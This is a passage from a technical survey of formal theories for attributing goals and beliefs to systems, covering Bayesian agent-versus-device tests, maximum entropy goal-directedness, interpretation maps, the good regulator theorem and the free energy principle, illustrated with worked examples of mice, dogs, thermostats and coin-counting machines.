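Orseau and colleagues picked the four goals by hand, which limits what their calculation can show. They note that someone might describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls. They did not include that goal, so the result shows only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon. Adding the goal would probably not have changed the result. In the open, several moves keep an agent away from walls equally well, so this goal does not predict that the triangle will go straight until it meets a wall and then turn right.

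Adding goals to the agent mixture can lengthen its code for the straight run, because each goal gets less weight. With N equally weighted goals instead of four, the code length rises by up to ln(N/4) nats. If none of the new goals fitted the run, the agent mixture would lose its 6.85-nat lead at about 3,800 goals. It would still be narrowly ahead with all 2,500 squares of a 50-by-50 grid listed as possible goals.

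A trivial goal, which values every outcome equally, predicts behaviour no better than chance. It makes every action optimal, and because equally good actions share the probability, each of the four moves gets a probability of 1/4. Goals tailored to the observed behaviour are a more serious problem. In the general theory, a utility function can depend on the whole history, so one such function rewards the triangle for stepping to the next corner of its loop. That goal would predict the triangle's circling almost perfectly. The theory can limit the influence of such goals only by giving complex ones less weight, and the verdict then depends on how the observer measures complexity.

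The two mixtures also use different information, since the agent's best moves come from a complete map, while the device reacts only to the cell in front and its last move. A device that tracked its position would do no better on a single run, because every square would be a new context. After nine runs along the same route, though, it would give each familiar move a probability of 10/13 on the tenth run. The agent description would still have an advantage if someone then put the triangle in an unfamiliar corner, much as people could predict that Dennett's mouse would take a fifth step when the bar moved.

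Beliefs are half of Dennett's strategy, but they play hardly any part in the experiments. The observer works out the best moves from the true map, which amounts to assuming that the triangle knows where everything is. Suppose the dog in the earlier example, whose owner has moved its bowl, runs ten squares towards the old place while the bowl is behind it. Every step is an error on the true map, so the goal of reaching the food has a code length of 13.4 nats, barely better than the 13.9 for guessing. If the observer instead uses the dog's own outdated map, every step is correct and the code length is 2.4 nats.

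The general theory can describe such a dog, because it allows the agent's model of the environment to be wrong and lets the agent correct it by Bayes' rule as new observations come in. But the agent mixture sums only over goals, so someone has to supply the dog's mistaken map before the calculation starts. Baker and colleagues, in contrast, infer the student's mistaken belief about the food trucks from his walk. One could add a second sum over possible starting beliefs, but the agent mixture would then have many more ways to fit any path and would have to spread its prior over all of them.

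Errors raise a similar difficulty. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is obviously trying to win, but loses because of systematic oversights. A model that treats every wrong move as equally likely would not capture this pattern, and might rate a fairly predictable player as barely an agent.

Xu and Rivera build on this work in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). Xu and Rivera note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and attempted experiments in more complex environments themselves.

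### Utility functions in a world of cells

Caspar Oesterheld had already applied Bayes' rule to the goals of physical systems, but his aim was to formalize preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Economists who formalize this idea usually begin with a list of agents and their utility functions. A physical description of the world doesn't include such a list, so Oesterheld tried to derive it from the physics in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2018; first published in *Synthese* in 2016).

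As a simple physics he used cellular automata, the family of grid worlds that includes Conway's Game of Life. An object in such a world is a *structure*, meaning any finite set of cells together with their states. A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the whole world. For a structure that exists at a given time, Oesterheld applies Bayes' rule:

P(utility function | structure) = P(structure | utility function) × P(utility function) / P(structure)

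To define the likelihood, Oesterheld imagines that someone chose the structure to maximize the utility function, and asks how probable it is that an approximately rational chooser would have picked this structure. He imagines a chooser because a pattern of cells does not choose anything in an obvious sense, and he connects this assumption with the one Dennett makes in the intentional stance. The prior favours simple utility functions.

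Suppose a chooser can pick from 1,000 structures, and picks at random among those that serve its purpose best. If only ten serve a certain purpose best, each of those ten has a probability of 1/10. If all 1,000 serve another purpose equally well, each has a probability of 1/1,000. Finding one of the ten therefore favours the first purpose over the second by 100 to 1, before taking priors into account. Oesterheld gives the example of entropy, which increases almost everywhere whatever structures are present, so hardly anyone would conclude that all those structures want it to increase.

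Oesterheld gives every structure some probability of having each utility function, instead of calculating whether it is an agent. He expects that a meaningless clump of cells will mostly get functions that rate all histories the same. Under those functions, its welfare makes no difference to which history is better. A structure's welfare is the average value of the actual history under all the utility functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A preference utilitarian should maximize the sum of this welfare over all structures at all times. Oesterheld therefore needs no separate test of who counts morally, such as consciousness or personhood.

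Oesterheld lists many of the difficulties himself. Nobody can compute the sum, even for a simulated world, and it may be infinite or depend on the order of its terms. Doubling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it doubles the function's contribution to the total. Calculating the likelihood requires an agreed theory of rational choice, which decision theorists do not have. Oesterheld also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the result. There are some grounds for this worry, because the definition counts every finite set of cells separately. A five-cell glider contains 31 overlapping sets, and the number roughly doubles with each extra cell.

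In Oesterheld's view, only the system's structure exists, and its preferences are nothing more than the probabilities assigned to possible utility functions, none of which is the true one. Orseau and colleagues are similarly modest about agency, but the answer matters much more when it determines whose preferences count.

### Scoring prediction without a posterior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how much a given goal helps to predict a system's behaviour, rather than a test of whether the system is an agent. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares a goal-based prediction with random guessing and needs no priors.

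One example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which side it is on. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

The observer first needs to know what behaviour this utility function predicts. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but a less competent mouse may want it too. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. They measure randomness by *entropy*, the average code length of the actions under the policy itself. Choosing the most random policy assumes nothing about the mouse's behaviour beyond its average utility. In a Markov decision process these policies follow a version of the softmax rule, with one value of β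 for each level of competence.

The observer then picks the policy from this family that best predicts the actual mouse, and subtracts the result for random guessing:

score = highest value, over β, of the average of [ln P(action | goal, β) − ln P(action | guessing)]

For the 80 per cent mouse, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random between the two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A 60 per cent mouse scores 0.02.

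The score is the number of nats per decision by which the goal shortens the code. Over twenty independent trials, the 80 per cent mouse would on average supply 3.9 nats of evidence, or odds of about 47 to 1, that it follows the goal-based policy rather than moving at random. The score measures how strongly the behaviour depends on where the cheese is. More trials make the estimate of the score more accurate, but they do not move the score towards certainty as they would a posterior.

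MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score. This avoids a problem with the softmax rule with a fixed β, under which the perfect mouse would seem more goal-directed if cheese were worth 2 instead of 1. Reversing the utilities doesn't change the score either. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

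The measure compares predicting from a goal with guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues' posterior compares it with another way of predicting. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm therefore gets the maximum score for keeping the room near its setting, just like the perfect mouse, although an engineer learns nothing new from being told that goal. MacDermott and colleagues justify their measure by Dennett's idea that ascribing goals is legitimate when it helps to predict, but they leave out the comparison with other ways of predicting, which Dennett needed to exclude the lectern. The lectern still scores zero on their measure because it has no alternative actions.

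If the observer does not know the goal, they can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a windy grid world of four rows and ten columns, where an agent has to reach a corner without stepping off a cliff. In one experiment they enlarged the target from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. When the goal was treated as unknown, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function with the highest score.

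| Target squares | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal, which the researchers used to produce the policy, is much lower when the target is larger, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the system is trying to reach the target. With two or more target squares, the search found a narrower goal that scored higher, since an optimal agent heads for the nearest target squares and ignores the rest. With a single square, the search failed to match the score of the actual goal, which shows that it does not always find the best utility function.

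Another experiment mixed random actions into the policy. With 10 per cent random actions, the score for the actual goal was only 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy with one target square. The softmax family probably accounts for much of the fall. It assigns very low probability to disastrous mistakes, but an agent that sometimes acts at random is as likely to do so beside the cliff as anywhere else. The best goal found by the search still scored 26.1.

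MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses to look at. If utility may depend directly on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they recommend leaving the actions out. A system's score will be misleadingly low if the observer overlooks the variables its goal depends on. They also warn that two almost identical policies can score very differently if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment.

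### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the measure gives strange results when nothing the system does affects the outcome. They change MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example in three ways. In the first version there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. They conclude from this version that any agent would count as directed towards anything it cannot influence. In the second, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

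MacDermott and colleagues had published a theorem that gives the opposite result. If the utility does not depend causally on the system's decisions, the score is zero. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it chooses actions uniformly at random, which predicts the system's actions no better than guessing. The theorem covers the missing cheese and also the stone, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept that it may. Another theorem by MacDermott and colleagues also gives the stone a score of zero, because the score can never exceed the logarithm of the number of available actions. The stone has only one, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

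Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when the highest possible score is zero, all behaviours are equally goal-directed, and the theorem has not shown that the mouse lacks the goal. But the score measures how much a hypothesis about a goal helps predict behaviour, not how behaviours rank within one environment. If the hypothesis that a mouse's goal is the cheese doesn't help predict one mouse's behaviour but improves prediction of another's by 0.69 nats, the two mice differ.

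The black hole is a harder case because the published theorem does not clearly apply. The theorem requires that no causal path lead from the decision to whatever determines the utility. The mouse's choice does affect its route, so someone could draw the causal diagram with a path from the choice, through the route, to the final state. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that whether the theorem applies then depends on how one draws the diagram. However, the definition still gives zero, because the proof uses only the fact that all policies have the same expected utility, which is true here on any diagram. The same reasoning supports Orseau and colleagues' formula, which predicts at chance when all actions are equally good.

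The observer's choice of target does change the result, and can determine whether a system counts as goal-directed. A mouse that always enters the black hole from the left scores zero if the target is ending up inside, but 0.69 if the target is being on the left just beforehand.

The missing cheese also supports a better objection than Rajcic and Søgaard's. Suppose the mouse searches every corner of the grid because it expects to find cheese. Anyone watching would say that it wants cheese, and use this to predict where it will look next. But its score for getting cheese is zero, because MacDermott and colleagues calculate utilities from the actual effects of the mouse's actions, and no action produces cheese. The theorem that answers the charge that the measure finds goals everywhere therefore also makes it miss a goal that depends on a false belief. MacDermott and colleagues do say that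 a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean that the system has none.

Rajcic and Søgaard want a measure that distinguishes having a goal from being able to reach it. They point to a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which tests what a system can do, then works out the best behaviour for a system with those abilities. The difficulty of separating goals from ability also arises when researchers simply compare behaviour with an optimal policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which language models had to find their way to a goal on a grid. The models made fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and had more obstacles. This could mean that they pursued the goal less consistently or that they were worse at finding the way, and the number of optimal moves alone is not enough to tell which.

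Rajcic and Søgaard also raise objections that the theorems do not answer. They ask, for example, whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score for the cheese is at least as high as its score for ending its hunger. This holds even if the mouse wants the cheese only as a means to end its hunger, so the measure cannot show which of the two it ultimately wants.

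Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the causal diagram contains loops, which the measure does not allow. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside the system avoids these problems. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that the same goal can be implemented in many ways that share no common feature. The experiment is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera's approach, because their classifiers examine a network's activity while it runs, not its weights.

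Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it depends on how well a formal model fits the system. The choice of model is indeed not objective, but two observers who agree on the possible actions, the target and the environment will calculate the same score for the mouse, even if they disagree about whether it wants the cheese.

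## Checking whether a system's states can consistently be read as beliefs

Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and others have developed theories in which an observer can attribute certain beliefs and goals to a system if the observer can update the beliefs as the system receives new inputs and the attribution never contradicts what the system does. Unlike MacDermott and colleagues' measure, these theories do not refer to the system's actual surroundings, so they can describe a creature that is completely wrong about the world, such as the mouse that searches for missing cheese. They also do not require an attribution to improve anyone's predictions.

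### As-if agency

In 2017, McGregor defined an *as-if agent* as a system whose effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that some formal theory of rationality prescribes for an agent with certain beliefs and goals. McGregor and colleagues quote this definition in a later paper. A system is an as-if agent only with respect to a particular theory and particular beliefs and goals. For example, the dog that goes to the kitchen is an as-if agent with respect to expected utility theory, a probability of 0.7 that there is food in the kitchen, and utilities of 10 for food and 4 for a run. It is also an as-if agent with respect to many other combinations of probabilities and utilities.

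Some computer scientists count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske held that such devices may behave like agents in some ways without being agents. McGregor's definition is neutral on whether they are agents. Even if Jonas and Dretske are right, we still need a theory to explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent.

### Interpretation maps

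*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) applied this approach to belief alone. Suppose an engineer knows what states a machine can be in, what inputs it can receive and how each input changes its state. To read the states as beliefs, the engineer has to supply a model and an *interpretation map*. The model lists some hypotheses about the outside world and gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis. The interpretation map is a function that assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over those hypotheses.

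The reading is consistent if the machine's changes of state always match Bayes' rule. Whenever an input can take the machine from one state to another, every hypothesis h must satisfy:

P(h | old state) × P(input | h) = P(input | old state) × P(h | new state)

The interpretation map provides the probabilities of h in the old and new states, and the model provides P(input | h). P(input | old state) is the average of P(input | h) over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities in the old state. Dividing both sides by this average gives Bayes' rule in its usual form. The machine only has to end up in a state to which the engineer's map already assigns the right posterior; it does not have to calculate anything. If the hidden thing can change between inputs, the model must also specify how it changes, and the machine must then match Bayesian filtering, the kind of updating that the agent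 in a POMDP does.

### Two machines that count coin tosses

In one example, Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that stores two numbers, both starting at 1. The machine adds one to the first number for each head and one to the second for each tail, so after three heads and one tail its state is (4, 2).

The engineer can read this state as a belief about the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. The hypotheses are all the biases from 0 to 1, and the map takes the state (i, j) to the distribution Beta(i, j). Beta(1, 1) gives every bias the same density. Beta(4, 2) has a density of 20h³(1 − h) at bias h, which favours biases above one half, and its average bias is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the next toss is a head, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h and divides it by 2/3, the probability of a head under the old belief. This gives 30h⁴(1 − h), the density of Beta(5, 2).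 The machine adds one to its first number and moves to the state (5, 2), which the map also takes to Beta(5, 2), so the reading is consistent for this toss. The same calculation works for every state and every toss.

A simpler machine stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Virgo and colleagues read it as deciding between two hypotheses, a bias toward heads of 0.75 and one of 0.25. Each head is three times as probable under the first hypothesis, and each tail three times as probable under the second. A head and a tail therefore cancel out, and a difference of k gives odds of 3ᵏ to 1 for the first hypothesis. A difference of 2 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9, and another head triples the odds to 27 to 1.

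The engineer can't read the simpler machine as having the Beta beliefs. It is in the same state after two heads as after three heads and one tail, but those tosses lead to different beliefs, Beta(3, 1) and Beta(4, 2). The first machine allows both readings, because the difference between heads and tails can always be calculated from the two counts.

| Tosses | State of the first machine | Read as a belief about every possible bias | Read as the probability that the bias is 0.75 and not 0.25 |
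|---|---|---|---|
| 2 heads | (3, 1) | Average bias 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | (4, 2) | Average bias 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | (5, 2) | Average bias 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 200 heads, 200 tails | (201, 201) | Average bias 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two readings can differ greatly. After 200 heads and 200 tails, the machine is about 95 per cent sure on the first reading that the bias is between 0.45 and 0.55, while on the second it is completely undecided between two biases, both far from one half. The machine's workings don't favour either reading, and Virgo and colleagues conclude that choosing between them requires information from outside the machine, such as what its designer intended.

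If someone connected the first machine to a door, so that it counted people going in and out, the engineer could still read it as holding beliefs about the bias of a coin, even though there was no coin. Those beliefs would be false, because people who go in usually come out again, whereas coin tosses are independent. But they would still be consistent, which is all that Virgo and colleagues require. They regard this as an advantage, because something that reasons well in one environment may reach false conclusions in another.

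### What consistency rules out

Every machine has at least one consistent reading, since the engineer can always use a model with a single hypothesis and read every state as certainty that the hypothesis is true. Informative readings are harder to find. Virgo and colleagues show that, for a machine with finitely many states, consistency depends only on which state changes are possible, not on how probable they are. If any input could take the machine from any state to any other, the only consistent readings give it the same belief in every state. This is because Bayes' rule allows only one posterior after a given input, so if the machine might then be in any state, the map has to assign that posterior to all of them.

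Very small faults can therefore greatly change which beliefs the exact consistency test allows. Suppose a counter has a one in a billion chance of slipping from any count to any other. The slips would barely affect Orseau and colleagues' calculation, because a model with a small error rate would predict the counter almost as well as a perfect one. But under the exact consistency test, the counter would have no beliefs that depend on its count. An engineer would naturally ignore the slips and interpret an idealised counter, but the test gives no limit on how much they may ignore. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate Bayesian reasoning, and these might solve this problem.

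The test allows the machine to go into any state after an input to which the beliefs attributed to it give zero probability, because Bayes' rule gives no posterior in that case. One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a machine with three states, which they interpret as being undecided between two hypotheses, being sure of the first, and being sure of the second. If the machine is sure of the first hypothesis and gets an input that is possible only under the second, it can change state at random and the interpretation is still consistent. Brafman and Tennenholtz's rule for updating a robot's beliefs has the same gap.

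### Adding goals and optimal actions

A machine that only updates beliefs has no goals. Biehl and Virgo add goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, for machines whose output depends only on their current state. The observer supplies a POMDP, including its rewards, and an interpretation map. For the interpretation to be consistent, the machine's states must update as beliefs about the POMDP's hidden state, and its output in each state must be the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

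The machine that stores the difference between heads and tails can illustrate this. Suppose it outputs "heads" when the difference is 2 or more, "tails" when it is −2 or less, and "pass" otherwise. An observer might read "heads" and "tails" as guesses about which way the coin is biased, with a reward of 1 for a right guess, a penalty of x for a wrong one and nothing for passing. If the machine's probability that the coin favours heads is p, the guess "heads" is worth:

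p − (1 − p)x

At a difference of 1, p is 0.75, so passing is better than guessing if x is more than 3. At a difference of 2, p is 0.9, so guessing is better if x is less than 9. The observer can therefore attribute to the machine any penalty between 3 and 9. But suppose a second machine guesses "heads" at a difference of 1 and passes at a difference of 2. Its guess would be optimal only if x were at most 3, and its pass only if x were at least 9, so no penalty fits both. The observer therefore cannot read this machine as having these beliefs and this kind of goal, although different beliefs or another kind of goal might still fit.

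In this example, the machine's guesses don't affect the coin, but in other cases an action can change the hidden state or affect what the machine learns, as listening does in the tiger problem, so the belief update has to account for the machine's last action. In an example that Biehl and Virgo adapt from Edward Sondik, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is above. Starting at 0, the machine takes the first action, and one of the two possible inputs moves its state to 0.25. It then takes the second action, and the other input moves its state to about 0.11, so it goes back to the first action.

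The machine never receives the rewards, and the rewards and hidden states don't have to exist outside the interpretation. The actions may be imaginary too, so an observer can consistently interpret a machine with no outputs as believing that it influences the world.

Biehl and Virgo contrast their test with Dennett's, in which an observer adopts the intentional stance because it improves their predictions. Biehl and Virgo's observer already knows the machine's states and how they change, so can predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Nozick's Martians, who could predict people from physics alone, could also use this test and would get the same answer as anyone else. Unlike Dennett's standard, however, the test does not exclude the lectern. The lectern has one state and one possible action, so an observer can give it a belief that never changes and a goal for which standing still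 is optimal.

### Attributing an environment to a policy

An observer often cannot see a system's internal states, so McGregor and colleagues work only with its policy, as Dennett's observer works only with behaviour. Their theorist attributes an imagined environment to the system. This environment takes the system's actions and returns its sensory inputs. At each step, it may also give a success signal, which the system never receives. McGregor and colleagues treat the system as trying to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once.

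McGregor and colleagues use a teleo-environment, named after *telos*, the Greek word for an end or purpose, to represent both what a system believes and what it wants. A teleo-environment is a *permissible attribution* if the system's policy is optimal for it, meaning that no other policy would have a higher probability of success. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers usually know the environment and infer only the goal. Here, the theorist does not know what environment the system believes it is in, so the attributed beliefs can change along with the attributed goal.

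This allows for false beliefs. If the dog's owner has moved its bowl, the theorist can attribute to the dog an environment in which the food is still behind the kitchen door and success means eating it. The dog's trip to the kitchen is optimal in that environment, wherever the bowl really is. Similarly, if the mouse searches in vain, the theorist can attribute to it an environment with cheese in one of the corners.

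McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, give reasons for describing systems in terms of beliefs and goals. They argue that someone can legitimately predict an event from an assumption about what will happen later, which resembles Aristotle's explanation by final causes. For example, if we expect a dog to end up at its food, we might predict that it will go round the sofa. Such predictions also need something like fallible beliefs, because the dog will sometimes go to the wrong place. On their account, this kind of explanation suits systems whose expected long-term behaviour helps to predict their short-term behaviour, provided that the theorist also knows what in the environment can affect them.

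### Updating as if success had not yet occurred

After each action and input, the system has a new policy for the remaining steps, and the theorist needs an attribution that fits it. McGregor and colleagues show that the theorist can find one by updating the old attribution with Bayes' rule, but must also assume that success has not yet occurred. They call this *value-laden filtering*.

In their example, an agent succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. If it fails, it enters environment Y. The agent cannot tell X from Y with its sensors. Only action A leads to success in X, and only action B does in Y. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives X a probability of 0.9, which seems to favour A. But the agent only needs to succeed once, and in X it already has. If the right action always works, an agent that chooses A after the first step succeeds at least once with probability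 0.9, while one that chooses B does so with probability 1. The optimal agent should therefore act as if it were certainly in Y.

A lost hiker might reason in the same way. She has texted for help, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the network is working and the text got through. If the network is working, a second text would get through too, but if it isn't, only a flare will bring help. She should fire the flare, because her second signal matters only if the text failed. This assumes that one successful call for help is enough. If she earned a reward for each successful call, she should send another text.

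A theorist using value-laden filtering would then attribute to the hiker a belief that the network is down, although she would say that it is probably working. McGregor and colleagues describe another attribution, in which the imagined environment allows success only once. The theorist can then use ordinary Bayesian updating and attribute to her the belief that her text probably got through and that a second one would achieve nothing. Both attributions are permissible because her behaviour is optimal under both, but only the second matches what she would say she believes.

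In either case, McGregor and colleagues prove only that the updated attribution is one of the permissible ones, and there are usually others. A theorist who begins with a permissible attribution can therefore keep it up to date indefinitely, but the theorem does not show that the system's real beliefs must change by value-laden filtering. This updating can fail if the policy is optimal only among those available to a system with limited memory.

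### Which policies an attribution can single out

Every policy is optimal for some imagined environment. For example, if success is impossible in an environment, all policies do equally well there, so all are optimal. We can attribute the belief that it is in such an environment to a thermostat, a chess player or a coin, but this does not help us predict what any of them will do.

A theorist might therefore look for an environment in which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one. Someone who knew this environment could work out everything the system would do. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning it never leaves an action to chance.

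First, a policy that sometimes acts at random cannot be the only optimal one. Suppose a creature at a fork tosses a coin to decide which way to go. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always going left and always going right. If tossing the coin is optimal, neither probability can be higher than the average, so both equal it, and always going left is also optimal.

Second, the theorist can construct a suitable environment for any deterministic policy. Suppose that every sequence of inputs is possible, that each action the policy prescribes is followed by success with probability one half, and that any other action makes success impossible from then on. Only a system that always follows the policy is then certain to succeed eventually. For a triangle that runs in circles, this amounts to attributing the belief that one wrong step would make success permanently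 impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such attributions are often useful, and accept that their theory cannot determine which permissible attributions are better.

The theorem does not identify a special class of agents, because deterministic behaviour is just as common in simple mechanisms. McGregor and colleagues compare their result with the representation theorems of decision theory. Those theorems also allow more than one set of numbers, but simple transformations relate the sets. Under their result, the permissible environments for a single policy may have very little in common.

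McGregor and colleagues also note that their attributions cannot distinguish between different ways of representing the same fact. Someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that the number of biscuits squared is 49. Yet both beliefs describe the same state of the jar, so they correspond to the same imagined environment. McGregor and colleagues suspect that capturing the difference would take a good deal of extra mathematics about how systems process information.

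### Good regulators

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that nothing can regulate a system well unless it is also a model of it. Their theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, and researchers in artificial life have since built many devices that do their jobs without any apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. On its definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment.

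The beliefs here are simpler. Each is a set of states the environment might be in, with no probabilities. An observer updates such a belief by working out where each state would lead after the regulator's action, then dropping the resulting states that don't match the new input. The new belief may be less precise than this, because the regulator is allowed to forget.

Consider a thermostat in a room where the temperature rises by one degree at each step if the heater is on and falls by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then turns the heater on if the temperature is 19 or below, and off if it is 20 or above. The observer wants the room to stay between 18 and 21 degrees. They look for a set of combinations of heater setting and temperature that all meet this goal and that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. Two such sets are:

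| Heater | Temperatures in the larger set | Temperature in the smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| On | 18, 19 or 20 | 19 |
| Off | 19, 20 or 21 | 20 |

Each row can also serve as a belief. On the larger set, when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees. The heater then raises the temperature to 19, 20 or 21. If the sensor reports "cold", only 19 remains possible, and the heater stays on. The belief is then 18, 19 or 20 again, which includes 19 but is less precise. If the sensor reports "warm", 20 and 21 remain possible, and the belief for the heater being off includes both.

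According to the theorem, a regulator keeps its system within the chosen limits, given a suitable starting point, exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs that always imply its goal is being met. The proof is short because the set of safe combinations and the table of beliefs are the same list arranged in two ways. Describing the thermostat as having a model therefore adds no facts about how it works.

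The vague belief and the exact belief in the table are both consistent, so the observer has to choose between them, as with McCarthy's two schemes for a thermostat. The observer also chose the limits of 18 and 21, and chose to treat the thermostat rather than the room as the agent. Virgo and colleagues therefore hold that the norms and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. They think the observer's choices are still constrained, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system's behavior, as Dennett argued in *Real Patterns*.

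The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which holds a door open without changing state. An observer can say that it always believes the door is in one of the permitted positions. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They call the doorstop's model trivial, and say the same of the models in devices that seem to work without them. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that engineers should start by building a model.

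So far, the theorem covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that behave randomly. But it also covers systems that regulate themselves. If an animal keeps its own temperature within safe limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings, even though its goal concerns only its body.

### The free energy principle

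The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* also interprets the internal states of physical systems as beliefs about the outside world. Its proponents have applied it to non-living things as well as to brains. Unlike the theories above, it usually assigns each system one privileged set of beliefs, derived from the system's actual environment.

In the versions that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor examine, the theorist separates the system's internal states from the external states of the world, with sensory states in between, and active states as well if the system acts. The theorist assumes that the long-run frequency of each combination of states no longer changes. For each sensory state, they calculate the average internal state and the average external state, and pair the two. They then read each internal state as a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the external state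 paired with it.

A thermometer shows roughly how this works. Suppose a lamp warms the thermometer's glass. When the glass is at 22 degrees, the mercury is on average 80 millimetres high and the room is on average at 20 degrees. The theorist reads a height of 80 millimetres as a belief centred on 20 degrees. This belief can be wrong on a particular day, but it cannot be consistently too high, because the averages already include the lamp's effect. With an interpretation map, an observer could instead attribute a model without a lamp, and so a belief that is consistently too high, provided that the updates were consistent.

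The assumption of stable long-run frequencies also excludes some systems, such as the machine that counts heads and tails, whose counts keep growing. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor can interpret this machine without assuming anything about its surroundings. However, their test requires exact Bayesian updating, whereas the free energy principle allows approximate Bayesian reasoning. They could not determine whether the beliefs that the principle attributes satisfy a consistency condition of their own. The good regulator theorem resembles part of Friston's argument, but Virgo and colleagues do not know whether the two are exactly connected.

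Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) suggest that an important idea behind the free energy principle may be that the best model to attribute is the one closest to the actual environment. This would give the engineer a reason to prefer one of the two readings of the counting machine. The reading that allows every possible bias is closer to the truth if someone tosses a fair coin, while the other is closer if they first pick one of two coins with biases of 0.75 and 0.25. For the dog, the engineer would choose the most accurate model that still fits its behaviour, which would be right about the kitchen, the door and the garden but wrong about the bowl. Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs gives much the same result, because it starts with true beliefs and adds a false one only when the behaviour requires it.

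## Are agent and mechanism competing hypotheses or two descriptions?

Dennett thought that a chess computer's opponent could treat it as a believer and its repairman could treat it as a circuit, and that both could be right. This is harder to accommodate in Orseau and colleagues' formula, where the probabilities of "agent" and "device" add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. When they move their triangle straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it is a device falls to about 0.001, although a rule for reacting to cells could produce every move.

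McGregor and colleagues regard a mechanistic description and a description in terms of beliefs and goals as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour of the same system, and explicitly deny that they are "two competing hypotheses". The first explains the behaviour by internal states that would produce it, while the second explains it by an environment and an aim for which it would be optimal. For example, a neuroscientist who traced every nerve signal in a dog walking to the kitchen would have no less reason to think the dog wanted food.

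Another problem is that agent and device are not mutually exclusive, as Bayes' rule requires of competing hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues' definition of a device covers every possible policy, so every agent is also a device. If "it is a device" were a claim about what the system is, it could never be less probable than "it is an agent".

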